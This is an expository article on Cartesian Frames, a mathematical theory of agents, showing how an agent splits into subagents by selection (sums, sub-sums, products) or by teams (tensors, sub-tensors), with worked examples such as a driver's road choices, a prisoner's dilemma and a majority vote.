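# How to split an agent into subagents that together give back the original

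## What it means to split an agent and get it back

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A subagent is a part of an agent that is itself an agent, and the whole is its superagent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a corporation with a sales department, a finance department and a personal assistant. The assistant might be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department. The paper also counts a person whose options have narrowed as a subagent of their earlier self. For example, someone who has committed to staying sober tonight has fewer options than they had this morning.

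Subagents recover an agent if combining them by a stated rule returns the original description of the agent, apart from differences declared irrelevant in advance. Finding such subagents and a rule for combining them is harder than naming parts. Without some such test, we could explain anything a person did by naming a part that wanted to do it, as in "my hungry self ate the cake."

### Two robots and a supervisor

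An example from Scott Garrabrant's *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) distinguishes the main ways of combining agents. A mining robot and a drilling robot each normally run by themselves, but both have an override mode that lets an AI supervisor make their decisions. The supervisor may choose which robot to take over and what that robot does, while the other robot carries on alone. Or something outside the supervisor, such as its human operator, may choose the robot, and the supervisor chooses only that robot's action. Or the supervisor may control both robots at once and direct them as a team.

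Suppose the mining robot has 3 possible actions and the drilling robot has 4. A supervisor that chooses which robot to control has 3 + 4 = 7 options. If the operator chooses the robot instead, the supervisor needs an action ready for either case, so its options are the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of actions, though only one action in the pair takes effect. A supervisor that controls both robots also has 12 pairs to choose from, but both actions take effect. These last two supervisors are different agents because the same pair has different effects on the world.

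When the supervisor or its operator picks a robot, the split is a disjunctive decomposition, in which one subagent at a time controls behaviour and something selects which. When the supervisor runs both robots together, the split is a team decomposition, in which all the subagents contribute to each act of the whole. A description of the supervisor must therefore include the robots, how their actions combine and, in the disjunctive case, who selects between them.

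### An agent as a matrix

Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, built a theory for stating all this exactly. He published it online in twelve posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020, and his 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents part of it to philosophers. Garrabrant introduced the reading of Chu spaces, the older mathematical objects underlying the theory, as agents. He was partly motivated by subagents. In the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he objects that game theory can divide the world into agents and everything else but cannot represent nontrivial agents that overlap.

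Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and · is a function that takes an option a and a state e to a world a·e. If A and E are finite, the frame is a matrix with options as rows, states as columns and worlds as entries. The image of the frame is the set of worlds that appear in the matrix.

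Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. On the seaside road, she gets a fine view in sunshine and no view under cloud, and in rain she gets no view and arrives late. The highway always gets her there on time. Each combination of road and weather gives an entry, which is a world labelled by how much she likes it.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
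|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The image is {1, 5, 7}. It contains 7, but she cannot bring about 7 on her own, since that also requires sunshine. The frame also doesn't determine what she should do. It includes no probability of rain, and although its labels are numbers that an economist would call utilities, no definition in the theory compares 7 with 5. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* states that the theory is about what options agents have, and that an account of what an agent does or should do can perhaps be added later. The 2021 paper likewise leaves probabilities over the environment to future work, and predicts that utilities will be simpler to add.

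A row can be a plan that depends on what the agent observes, not just a single physical act. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent that sees the weather before deciding about an umbrella has four rows: carry it always, never, only in rain, or only in sun. If the driver has a reliable forecast, she can choose between two roads for each of three kinds of weather, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. But under cloud both roads lead to 5, so plans that differ only in her choice under cloud have identical rows. That leaves four distinct rows: (1, 5, 7), (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 7).

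The theory treats such duplicate rows as one option because nothing in the world depends on which one the agent picks. It treats duplicate columns as one state of the environment. Deleting all duplicates gives the frame's biextensional collapse, and *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) notes that the order of deletion makes no difference. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same after relabeling rows and columns. The theory counts equivalent frames as the same, so a recovered frame only has to be equivalent to the original.

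How much collapses depends on how finely W describes the world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and the cupboard holds only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the agent gets, all four columns are different. If they record only enjoyment, 2 for any fruit and 3 for chocolate, the two cupboards without chocolate have the same column, and so do the two with it, so the matrix shrinks from four columns to two. Anyone testing recovery therefore has to fix W first, or a split could pass only because W had become too coarse to show the error.

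To compare frames that are not equivalent, the theory uses morphisms. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions (g, h). The function g runs forward, from the options in A to the options in B. The function h runs backward, from the states in F to the states in E. Together they must satisfy

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

In the slides for the talk *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) describes a morphism as an interface through which the agent of C can interact with the environment of D. Translation runs in two directions because C's agent needs its own options translated into D's options, and D's states translated back into states of C's environment. The equation requires the resulting world to be the same whichever translation is used.

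Now suppose the driver discovers a country road, as fast as the highway, with a nice view in any weather. Her new frame D has the two old rows and a third, (6, 6, 6). Let g send each old road to itself in the new frame, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. For the seaside road in rain, both sides of the equation equal 1, and the other five cases work the same way. So there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one. There is none in the other direction, because the country road would have to map to an old road whose row contains a 6, and neither old row does.

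Garrabrant also takes the existence of a morphism from C to D to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Strength here concerns what an agent can do, regardless of what anyone thinks of the result. For example, a driver with only the country road has the frame (6, 6, 6), and one with only the highway has (5, 5, 5). Most people would rather be the first driver, but no morphism connects the two frames in either direction, because the drivers never reach the same world.

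Morphisms in both directions are also too weak a test of sameness. Suppose worlds record only whether a picnic gets rain (r) or sun (s). Ann has no choice of place, so her frame is the single row (r, s). Bob can choose between two towns with separate weather, so his frame has the rows (r, r, s, s) and (r, s, r, s). One morphism from Ann's frame to Bob's sends her one option to the first town and each of his columns to the weather there. A morphism from Bob's frame to Ann's sends both towns to her one option, her rain to "rain in both towns" and her sun to "sun in both towns". Each agent is thus at least as strong as the other. But Bob can choose between rain and sun when only one town gets rain, while Ann never has a choice. The frames are not equivalent, because neither matrix has a duplicate row or column and they differ in size, so a split of Ann that gave back Bob would have failed.

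### Three questions about any split

Three questions apply to every proposed decomposition: do the parts recover the whole, what rule combines them, and would other parts work equally well?

We can split the driver with three roads into a seaside subagent, with the row (1, 5, 7), and an inland subagent, with the rows (5, 5, 5) and (6, 6, 6). She chooses which of them drives. Stacking their rows over the same weather columns gives back her matrix, so the two subagents recover her by selection. The frame theory's general operation for this is the sum, and a variant, the sub-sum, removes unwanted columns. A seaside subagent and a highway subagent would not recover her, because neither can take the country road.

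Other parts also give back the original agent. There are three ways to divide three roads between two subagents without overlap, and one way to give each road a subagent of its own. Overlapping parts work too. If both subagents can take the highway, the stacked matrix has a duplicate row, which the collapse deletes.

The driver's matrix doesn't even determine the rule by which her subagents combine. Suppose a navigator chooses "coast" or "inland" while a second subagent chooses which road to take if they go inland, the highway or the country road. They act at the same time, as a team, and have 2 × 2 = 4 joint options. Both options with "coast" produce the row (1, 5, 7), and deleting the duplicate gives the driver's matrix again. (For teams, the corresponding operations are the tensor and the sub-tensor.) Her options are therefore consistent with subagents that take turns and with subagents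 that cooperate. The third question, called identification, is whether an agent's description uniquely determines its subagents, and in this example it does not.

Before we can answer any of these questions, we must decide which description of the agent has to come back. A frame describes options. We could instead describe the agent by its choices, meaning what it picks from each menu. A menu is the set of alternatives available on one occasion. We could also use the agent's preferences among alternatives, the probabilities of its outputs, or its policy, which is the rule that maps its observations to actions.

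Which splits succeed depends on what the subagents must give back. Suppose the driver takes the country road whenever all three roads are open. If we record only those choices, a single subagent that knows only the country road recovers the record but loses her other two options. Preferences add information that neither the record nor the frame contains. If rain, cloud and sun are equally likely and she goes by the average of her labels, the seaside road is worth (1 + 5 + 7) / 3, or about 4.3, so she ranks it below the highway at 5 and the country road at 6. If sunshine is certain, the seaside road is worth 7 and she ranks it first, even though the frame is the same.

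Whether the parts and the whole have the same alternatives also depends on the description. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point against social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group preference. In its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, the group ranks the same alternatives as its members. The theorem shows that for some groups of rational individuals, no rational group preference meets certain desirable conditions. In the frame theory, the superagent's options can differ from those of its subagents. For example, the supervisor in charge of both robots has 12 joint actions, and neither robot can perform any of them alone.

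Subagents can also reproduce an agent's output probabilities without reproducing its policy. Suppose the driver takes the seaside road when the forecast is sunny, which is 30% of days, and the country road otherwise. A lottery that puts a seaside subagent at the wheel on 30% of days and a country subagent on the other 70% reproduces those percentages exactly. But the lottery doesn't depend on the forecast, so it would send her to the seaside on 30% of rainy days, whereas her own policy is to take the country road on all of them.

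## Splitting by selecting which subagent acts

Any Cartesian frame splits into subagents that take turns, and the procedure is short. Let C = (A, E, ·) be the agent.

1. Choose a subset B of the options in A.
2. Form the agent that has committed itself to B. Its frame, C₁, has the rows of C that belong to B and all of C's columns.
3. Form the agent that has committed itself to the other options. Its frame, C₂, has the remaining rows and, again, all the columns.
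4. Take the sum of C₁ and C₂. The sum has the options of both parts. Its columns are pairs (e, f), where C₁'s agent faces the state e if it acts and C₂'s agent faces the state f if it acts.
5. Keep the columns in which e and f are the same state, and delete the others.

This returns C with each column e renamed (e, e). Every option in A belongs to exactly one part, so the new matrix has the same options as C. For any option a and surviving column (e, e), C₁'s agent acts if a is in B, and C₂'s agent acts otherwise. Whichever agent acts faces e, so the result is a·e. Column (e, e) therefore has the same entries as column e of C, and there is one such column for each state e in E.

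For the driver with three roads, let B contain only the seaside road. Each part can have any of three kinds of weather, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 columns, including "rain if she takes the seaside road, sun if she goes inland". Step 5 deletes the six columns in which the two parts have different weather, leaving her original three columns.

An agent can also commit to a result instead of a list of options. In Garrabrant's definition, committing to a set S of worlds means keeping the options whose rows lie entirely inside S. If the driver commits to a result of at least 5, she keeps the highway and the country road and gives up the seaside road, whose row contains a 1. The second subagent must then be the agent with all her other options, in this case the seaside road. The agent committed to a result worse than 5 would not work as the second subagent. It has no options, because no road guarantees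 such a result, so the seaside road would be lost.

### What the sum adds

For two frames C₁ = (A₁, E₁, ·₁) and C₂ = (A₂, E₂, ·₂), the sum is

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (A₁ ⊔ A₂, E₁ × E₂, ⋄),

where a⋄(e, f) is a·₁e if a comes from A₁, and a·₂f if a comes from A₂. The symbol ⊔ stands for disjoint union, which keeps two labelled copies of any option that the parts share. The sum thus adds the numbers of options and multiplies the numbers of states.

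The environment's states multiply because each one must include a response to either subagent. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) illustrates this with Rebecca, who might play chess or might put her plate down on the board and have lunch. Rebecca the chess player chooses among openings, Rebecca the eater chooses among her own options, and the Rebecca who can do either is the sum of the two. The post also describes the sum as a sequence in which the agent first chooses which game to play, and then the environment picks its state based on that choice while the agent picks its move within the game. This description fits the example because anyone across the board can see whether Rebecca is playing or eating.

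The environment's response can depend on which subagent acts, but not on what that subagent does. Garrabrant's slides give an example in which two frames, each with two rows and two columns, have a sum with four rows and four columns. In the column that pairs the first state of one frame with the second state of the other, the first frame's rows take their entries from its first column, and the second frame's rows take theirs from its second column. Finer splits therefore let the environment respond to more of the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has four options and faces two states. Splitting the options into two pairs gives a sum with 2 × 2 = 4 columns. Giving each option its own subagent gives 2⁴ = 16 columns, only two of which belong to the original agent.

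The order and grouping in which we add the parts make no difference, so we can split an agent into many subagents by splitting off one at a time. Adding one particular frame changes nothing. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the theory's main definitions, calls this frame 0 and gives it no options and a single state. The driver committed to a world worse than 5 is equivalent to 0, because she has no options, and columns with no entries are all duplicates of each other. Adding her to the inland subagent therefore gives back the inland subagent.

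*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* also proves that the sum's agent is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both parts. The original agent is at least as strong as each part, because it has that part's options and faces the same states. So the original agent is at least as strong as the sum's agent, and any extra columns in the sum can only make the sum's agent weaker.

### Alice, Bob and sixteen sets of columns

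Garrabrant shows the extra columns in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move, and the worlds are Alice's utilities.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 |

Alice committed to cooperating has the single row (2, 0), and Alice committed to defecting has the single row (3, 1). Their sum is not Alice, because it has 2 × 2 = 4 columns and Alice has only 2.

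| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last two columns, Bob's move depends on Alice's, which he cannot see in this game, so those columns don't belong. If Bob moved second and could see Alice's move, all four columns would belong and the plain sum would be right. The sum takes only the two matrices as input, and neither records whether Bob can see Alice's move.

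Alice in the sum is strictly weaker than the original Alice. A morphism from the original frame to the sum would have to send each of Alice's options to itself, since the two rows have no number in common. It would then have to send "Bob copies Alice" back to a column of the original frame with 2 above 1, and there is no such column.

We might miss the difference if we only asked what Alice can guarantee. In the theory, an agent can ensure a set of worlds if every world in one of its rows is in that set. Cooperating leads to 2 or 0 in both frames, and defecting leads to 3 or 1 in both, so the two Alices can ensure the same sets.

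To remove unwanted columns without removing too many, Garrabrant defines the sub-sum. A sub-sum of C₁ and C₂ is a frame (A₁ ⊔ A₂, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of E₁ × E₂ and ⋄ works as it does in the sum. Deleting C₂'s rows must leave a frame equivalent to C₁, and deleting C₁'s rows must leave one equivalent to C₂. This means each subagent still faces every distinct state that it faced on its own. There can be many sub-sums, and C₁ ⊞ C₂ is the set of all of them. If both parts have at least one state, the set includes the plain sum.

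Four columns have 2⁴ = 16 subsets. For Alice, the restriction requires that the cooperating row still contain both 2 and 0 after we delete the defecting row, and that the defecting row still contain both 3 and 1 after we delete the cooperating row. So a subset gives a sub-sum exactly when all four numbers appear.

Keeping all four columns works. Two columns contain all four numbers only if they differ in both rows, and two pairs do: "cooperates" with "defects", and "copies" with "opposite". Any three columns include one of those pairs, so all four sets of three work. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sub-sums.

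The other nine subsets each lose at least one number. The empty set has none, and each of the four single columns has only two. The remaining four subsets are pairs of columns that agree in one row.

| Columns kept | Number lost | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, copies | 0 | Cooperating always gives 2 |
| Cooperates, opposite | 1 | Defecting always gives 3 |
| Defects, copies | 3 | Defecting always gives 1 |
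| Defects, opposite | 2 | Cooperating always gives 0 |

In each of these pairs, one of the two committed Alices has become a different agent. With "cooperates" and "copies", for example, the Alice who has committed to cooperating is certain to get 2, whereas the original Alice might get 0.

### When the parts determine the whole

No two of the seven sub-sums are equivalent agents, because none has a duplicate row or column and each has a different set of columns. All seven have the same two parts, so we cannot determine from the parts alone which one we split.

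The difference matters when someone uses the frame to decide what Alice should do. In her original frame, defecting gives her a higher number than cooperating in every column, which is the usual argument for defecting. The frame with only the "copies" and "opposite" columns is also a sub-sum. In that frame, cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 1 if Bob copies her, while cooperating gives her 0 and defecting gives her 3 if he does the opposite, so neither option is better in every column. The argument for defecting relies on comparing Alice's two options against the same Bob, and the two separate rows do not show which entries involve the same Bob.

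How many different wholes two parts can form depends on how many distinct columns each part has. If one part has m distinct columns and the other has n, the plain sum has m × n distinct columns, one for each pairing. Up to duplicates, a sub-sum is any selection of these pairings that uses every column of each part at least once.

Two parts with three distinct columns each can have as many as 265 sub-sums. Each column of the first part needs at least one partner from the second, so it has 7 possible sets of partners, which gives 7³ = 343 selections. Each column of the second part needs a partner too, so for each of its three columns we subtract the 3³ = 27 selections that leave it out. The 3 selections that leave out two columns are subtracted twice, so we add 3 back, which gives 343 − 81 + 3 = 265.

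If one part has only one distinct column, there is only one selection, since every column of the other part must pair with it. In the driver's case, the inland subagent has the rows (5, 5, 5) and (6, 6, 6), so its three columns are identical. The nine columns of the plain sum therefore reduce to 3 × 1 = 3, and these are the driver's own. Step 5 of the procedure was harmless but unnecessary, because the weather inland makes no difference to her.

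So two parts determine the whole only when at least one part's results do not depend on the environment. In every other case, the split must also include the set X of paired columns. For Alice, X has two entries, one where Bob cooperates whatever she does and one where he defects whatever she does. The two rows already show what she can do, and X adds what Bob can respond to.

### Subagents with options in common

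The subagents' options can overlap. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are sets of options that together cover A. We sum the agent committed to B₁ and the agent committed to B₂, keeping only the columns in which both face the same state. An option in both sets then has two identical rows, which the collapse merges, leaving C.

Suppose one driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and another can take the seaside road or the country road. Each driver has three distinct columns, so the plain sum has 3 × 3 = 9 columns. It also has four distinct rows, because the seaside road appears once for each driver, and those two rows differ in columns where the first driver would get rain on that road and the second would get sun. If we keep only the three columns with the same weather for both drivers, the two seaside rows match, and the collapse merges them to give back the original three roads.

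The two parts must together cover every option, because no choice of columns can restore a row missing from both. An option can be left out only if it duplicates one we kept, in which case the result is still equivalent to C.

Many more splits succeed if the subagents' options can overlap. With three roads and two subagents that each lack some road, allowing overlap raises the number of splits from three to six. With ten options, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 splits into two nonempty parts without overlap, and (3¹⁰ − 2 × 2¹⁰ + 1)/2 = 28,501 if the parts can overlap but each must lack some option. All of these splits recover the agent when we keep the right columns.

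This is a weak kind of success, because the procedure works for every subset B of every frame. That it works for a given agent is therefore no evidence that the agent contains those two subagents in any deeper sense. It only shows that we can describe an agent one group of options at a time without losing anything, provided we keep X.

We also learn little from it about how the selection happens. When the subagents have no options in common, choosing an option determines which subagent acts, so we need no separate selector. When their options overlap, either subagent can produce the same behaviour. Someone who sees the driver on the seaside road cannot tell which of the two overlapping drivers is acting, and the recovered frame doesn't show it either, because the collapse has merged the two rows.

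### Additive subagents

A part that we can complete in this way is an additive subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues call it additive because we only have to add options to the subagent to get back the superagent. In their example, the driver before she discovers the country road is an additive subagent of the driver with all three roads. We can also read this subagent as the later driver after she resolves not to use the country road.

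There are several equivalent definitions, and they are useful for different things.

Under the sub-sum definition, C is an additive subagent of D if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some frame C′. This is the definition to use for recovering the original agent, because it requires a C′ that completes C to give D.

Any C′ that completes C in this way is a **brother** of C in D, and C is an additive subagent of D if it has a brother there. In Garrabrant's example, someone has committed to carrying an umbrella, and a brother is the version of that person who committed to leaving it at home. A brother supplies what the subagent lacks, but a subagent can have several brothers because the parts can overlap. For example, the inland driver is a brother of the driver with only the seaside road, and so is the full driver, who already has all three roads.

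Under the **committing definition**, C is an additive subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W, such that C is equivalent to the frame with options X and states Z, and D is equivalent to the frame with options Y and states Z. Both frames take their entries from f. This means some version of C is some version of D with rows deleted. This is usually the easiest definition to apply to a matrix, but we may need to find the right versions first, because C may look as if it faces a different environment. For example, after collapse, the inland driver has two rows and one column, while the full driver has three columns. If we restore the duplicate columns, the inland driver's rows are two of the full driver's.

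The **currying definition** builds the subagent in two stages. Let M be a frame whose "worlds" are D's options. M's agent and environment together produce an option of D, and that option and D's environment then produce a world. The resulting frame is written D°(M). C is an additive subagent of D if it is equivalent to D°(M) for some M whose environment has exactly one state. M's environment then has no influence, so M's agent alone chooses among D's options. For the driver who avoids the coast, M is a single column with the entries "highway" and "country road". If a passenger could influence which road the driver takes, M would need more columns, and the driver might no longer be an additive subagent. The definition therefore helps distinguish a commitment from a share in a joint decision.

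Additive subagents have the properties we expect of commitments. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the relation is transitive, so a driver who gives up the seaside road and later the highway is still an additive subagent of the original driver. Every agent is an additive subagent of itself, since a commitment can rule nothing out, and making the same commitment twice has the same effect as making it once.

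A driver who can take any of the three roads and is promised sunshine is not an additive subagent of the same driver without the promise. With the promise, her frame has the single column 7, 5, 6. An additive subagent could get a 7 only by keeping the seaside row, which also contains a 1. The promise removes columns but keeps every row. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation assuming, and it is the same as committing with the roles of agent and environment exchanged.

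### When the environment selects

The same exchange turns the sum into an operation called the product, in which the environment selects the subagent. In the example of the two robots, this is the case where the human operator picks the robot. For the frames C₁ and C₂ above, the product is

C₁ & C₂ = (A₁ × A₂, E₁ ⊔ E₂, ⋄),

where (a, b)⋄e is a·₁e if e comes from E₁, and b·₂e if e comes from E₂. The agent's options are pairs, as the supervisor's were, and the environment's state determines which member of the pair takes effect. The product adds the numbers of states and multiplies the numbers of options. We can also get it from the sum by exchanging the rows and columns of both frames, adding them, and exchanging rows and columns again.

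*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives an example with two frames. It is raining in one and sunny in the other, and in both the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The product of the two frames is exactly the agent that sees the weather before deciding and has four plans.

The driver with a reliable forecast can be split the same way. If her only choices are the seaside road and the highway, she is the product of a rainy-day driver, a cloudy-day driver and a sunny-day driver, each with two roads and one kind of weather. The product's rows are her eight plans.

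Without a forecast, the product of those same three drivers includes plans she cannot carry out, such as "seaside in sun, highway in rain". To recover her, we keep only the rows that use the same road in all weather, as step 5 kept only the columns with the same state for both subagents. The plain product is right if the agent can see which subagent the environment has selected, and the plain sum is right only if the environment can see which subagent the agent has selected.

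The two operations also differ in what the resulting agent can guarantee. It follows from the definitions that a sum can ensure whatever either of its parts can ensure, as long as both parts have at least one state. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) notes that a product can ensure only what both of its parts can. For example, the rainy-day driver gets 1 on the seaside road and 5 on the highway, while the sunny-day driver gets 7 and 5. If the weather determines which of them she is, she can guarantee a 5 by planning to take the highway in either weather, but not a 7. If she could select which driver to be, she would be choosing the weather as well as the road, and she could guarantee a 7 by choosing sunshine and the seaside road.

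## Splitting into a team that acts together

We can also split an agent into two members who act at the same time. Garrabrant and colleagues call the procedure externalizing, because it moves part of the agent's choice into the environment that the other part faces. Let C = (A, E, ·) be an agent with at least one option.

1. Divide the options in A into groups, with every option in exactly one group. Call the set of groups G.
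2. Let the first member choose a group.
3. Let the second member choose a rule that picks one option from each group. Call the set of these rules A/G.
4. Combine a group k and a rule q by carrying out q(k), the option that the rule picks from that group.
5. Keep C's columns as they are, and delete duplicate rows.

This gives back C. Every joint act carries out an option in A, so the team can't do anything the agent couldn't. Every option in A belongs to some group, and some rule picks it from that group, so the team can still do everything the agent could.

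Suppose the driver finds a fourth road, along the cliffs, with the row (2, 4, 9). We put the seaside and cliff roads in one group and the highway and country road in another. A navigator chooses "coast" or "inland", and a planner chooses one of 2 × 2 = 4 rules, such as "the cliff road if we go to the coast, the highway if we go inland". They have 2 × 4 = 8 joint acts.

| Planner's rule | Navigator chooses coast | Navigator chooses inland |
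|---|---|---|
| Seaside, highway | Seaside | Highway |
| Seaside, country | Seaside | Country |
| Cliff, highway | Cliff | Highway |
| Cliff, country | Cliff | Country |

Each road appears twice, because half of every rule has no effect. Deleting the four duplicates leaves the original four roads.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the team is always equivalent to the agent. In a footnote to the proof, they also call the maps between the team and the agent bijective, which would mean that joint acts and options match one to one. That is wrong here, because there are eight joint acts and four roads, but the proof requires only equivalence.

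The two members face different environments. The navigator has 2 rows and 4 × 3 = 12 columns, one for each combination of a rule and a kind of weather. The planner has 4 rows and 2 × 3 = 6 columns, one for each combination of a group and a kind of weather. Neither can guarantee a particular road, because the navigator can only narrow the choice to two and the planner doesn't control which half of the rule takes effect.

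Other teams also recover the driver. Since both groups contain two roads, we could replace the planner with someone who has just two options, "the first road in the group" and "the second road in the group". This team has 2 × 2 = 4 joint acts with no duplicates, and the navigator's frame has 2 × 3 = 6 columns instead of 12. We could also group the roads differently. There are 15 ways to divide four roads into groups, and all of them recover the driver, although in two of them one member makes the whole choice (the planner if all the roads are in one group, the navigator if each road is its own group). So, as with selection, recovering the driver is not by itself evidence that the driver really contains a navigator.

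An operation in the other direction, called internalizing, gives the agent a choice that its environment used to make, but it doesn't always undo externalizing. If we give the planner the choice between coast and inland, internalizing lets the environment pick the weather separately for each group, as in the sum, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 columns. Only three are distinct here, because the weather makes no difference inland. If rain slowed down the highway, some of the extra columns would be distinct too.

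### The tensor

Step 5 of the procedure used the original agent's columns. If we have only the members' frames, we need an operation that works out which columns the team could have. That operation is the tensor. For a first member C = (A, E, ·) and a second member D = (B, F, ⋆), it is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄).

The team's options are pairs (a, b), one option for each member. D\* is D with rows and columns exchanged, and hom(C, D\*) is the set of all morphisms from C to D\*. Each of these morphisms is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

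a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

The world on both sides of this equation is the entry (a, b)⋄(g, h).

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* explains why the environment takes this form. Before the two members join, the second is part of the first's environment. Once everything outside the team is fixed, each option b of the second member puts the first member's environment in some state h(b). Likewise, g(a) is the state of the second member's environment when the first member does a. We can therefore work out the result of a joint act from either member's frame, and both frames must give the same world. Each state of the team's environment is one consistent way for each member to be part of the other's environment.

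For small frames, we can find these states by filling in grids. Each grid has a row for each of the first member's options, a column for each of the second's, and a world in every cell. A grid is a state of the team's environment if each of its columns is a column of C and each of its rows is a column of D. For the navigator and the planner, only three grids meet this condition, one for each kind of weather, so their tensor gives back the driver with four roads.

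The order and grouping of the members make no difference, so we can build a large team by adding one member at a time. Adding a powerless bystander, who has one option and a column for every possible world, also changes nothing. The post proves that the tensor distributes over the sum as well:

(C₁ ⊕ C₂) ⊗ D ≅ (C₁ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₂ ⊗ D).

If one member of a team can act as either of two agents, the team is the same as an agent who chooses between two teams, one with each version of that member. So a split by selection inside a member is also a split by selection of the whole team.

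### Two players with a button

Garrabrant uses a game to show that the tensor can contain too many columns. Two players each have a button, and pressing either one destroys the Earth. The possible worlds are 0, where the Earth is gone, and 1, where it survives. Both players have the same frame.

| | The other presses | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | 0 |
| Refrain | 0 | 1 |

In each grid, the result is 0 if either player presses, because the "press" row contains only 0s. If both refrain, the players' frames allow either 0 or 1. That makes two grids, so the tensor has two columns.

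| | Only these two matter | The Earth is lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first presses | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second presses | 0 | 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 | 0 |

The second column belongs in a game where a third person also has a button, not in the two-player game. In the two-player game, the team can guarantee by refraining that the Earth survives, but with a third player it can't.

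Garrabrant defines the sub-tensor, the counterpart of the sub-sum, to remove unwanted columns from the tensor. A sub-tensor of C and D is a frame (A × B, X, ⋄), where A and B are the options of C and D, X is a subset of hom(C, D\*), and ⋄ works as it does in the tensor. We must still be able to recover both C and D. If we move B into the environment, the resulting frame, with options A and states B × X, must be equivalent to C. If we move A there instead, the resulting frame, with options B and states A × X, must be equivalent to D. C ⊠ D is the set of all sub-tensors of C and D.

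The two columns of the button game have four subsets. Keeping both columns works, and so does keeping only the first, because a player who refrains still gets 0 if the teammate presses and 1 if the teammate refrains. Keeping only the second column fails because no act then leads to 1. Keeping no columns also fails. The same two members can therefore form two different teams.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point with a similar game in which Alice and Bob can each press a big red button. Their two frames don't uniquely determine the team's frame, because both allow for a third person, Charlie, to press it. Shah adds that the ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button. Then the world in which Alice and Bob both refrain and Charlie presses differs from every world in their frames, so no grid can contain it.

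### A vote with and without the ballots

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows how much the choice of worlds matters with an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time on whether to have a party. In the first version, each world specifies all three votes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Each voter has two options and faces four states, one for each way the other two can vote.

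To get the team of Jack and Kate, we need a function from Jack's two options to Kate's four states and one from Kate's two options to Jack's four states. There are 4² = 16 of each, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, but only two of them are morphisms. Each cell of the grid must record the votes that Jack and Kate cast there, so only Luke's vote is open. Each column of the grid corresponds to one of Jack's states, which fixes how Kate and Luke vote, so Luke's vote is the same all the way down the column. Each row corresponds to one of Kate's states, so Luke's vote is also the same all the way across the row. Luke's vote is therefore the same in the whole grid, and there is one grid for each of his two possible votes.

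| | Luke votes against | Luke votes for |
|---|---|---|
| Jack and Kate vote for | Jack, Kate | Jack, Kate, Luke |
| Only Jack votes for | Jack | Jack, Luke |
| Only Kate votes for | Kate | Kate, Luke |
| Neither votes for | Nobody | Luke |

The entries list who voted for the party. This frame correctly represents the team of Jack and Kate. It is also Luke's frame with rows and columns exchanged, as expected, because Luke's environment consists only of Jack and Kate.

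Now let the worlds record only whether the party happens, Y or N, with the majority deciding. Jack's frame collapses to three columns.

| | Others both against | Others split | Others both for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack votes for | N | Y | Y |
| Jack votes against | N | N | Y |

Kate's frame is the same. If we take the correct team from the table of ballots and replace each entry with Y or N, we get two columns, one for each way Luke can vote. But the tensor of the two small frames has six columns.

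| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Only Jack votes for | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| Only Kate votes for | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Neither votes for | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

Columns 2 and 5 are correct because the party needs both votes when Luke is against and one when he is in favour. In column 3 Kate is a dictator, meaning her vote alone decides. Jack is the dictator in column 4, and Luke is in columns 1 and 6.

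These extra columns appear because the small frames leave information out. Jack's three columns show only that his voting for the party never prevents it, and Kate's show the same about her vote. The tensor therefore contains every way the result can depend on their two votes without a vote for the party ever preventing it. Of the 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill a grid with Y and N, exactly six meet this condition.

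All six columns would be correct for the post's second version of the vote, in which the voters cast their ballots and then flip a coin. If it lands heads, the majority wins. If it lands tails, one voter chosen at random becomes dictator. Jack's and Kate's frames collapse to the same three columns as before, so we can't tell from them whether the system is majority rule or the one with the coin.

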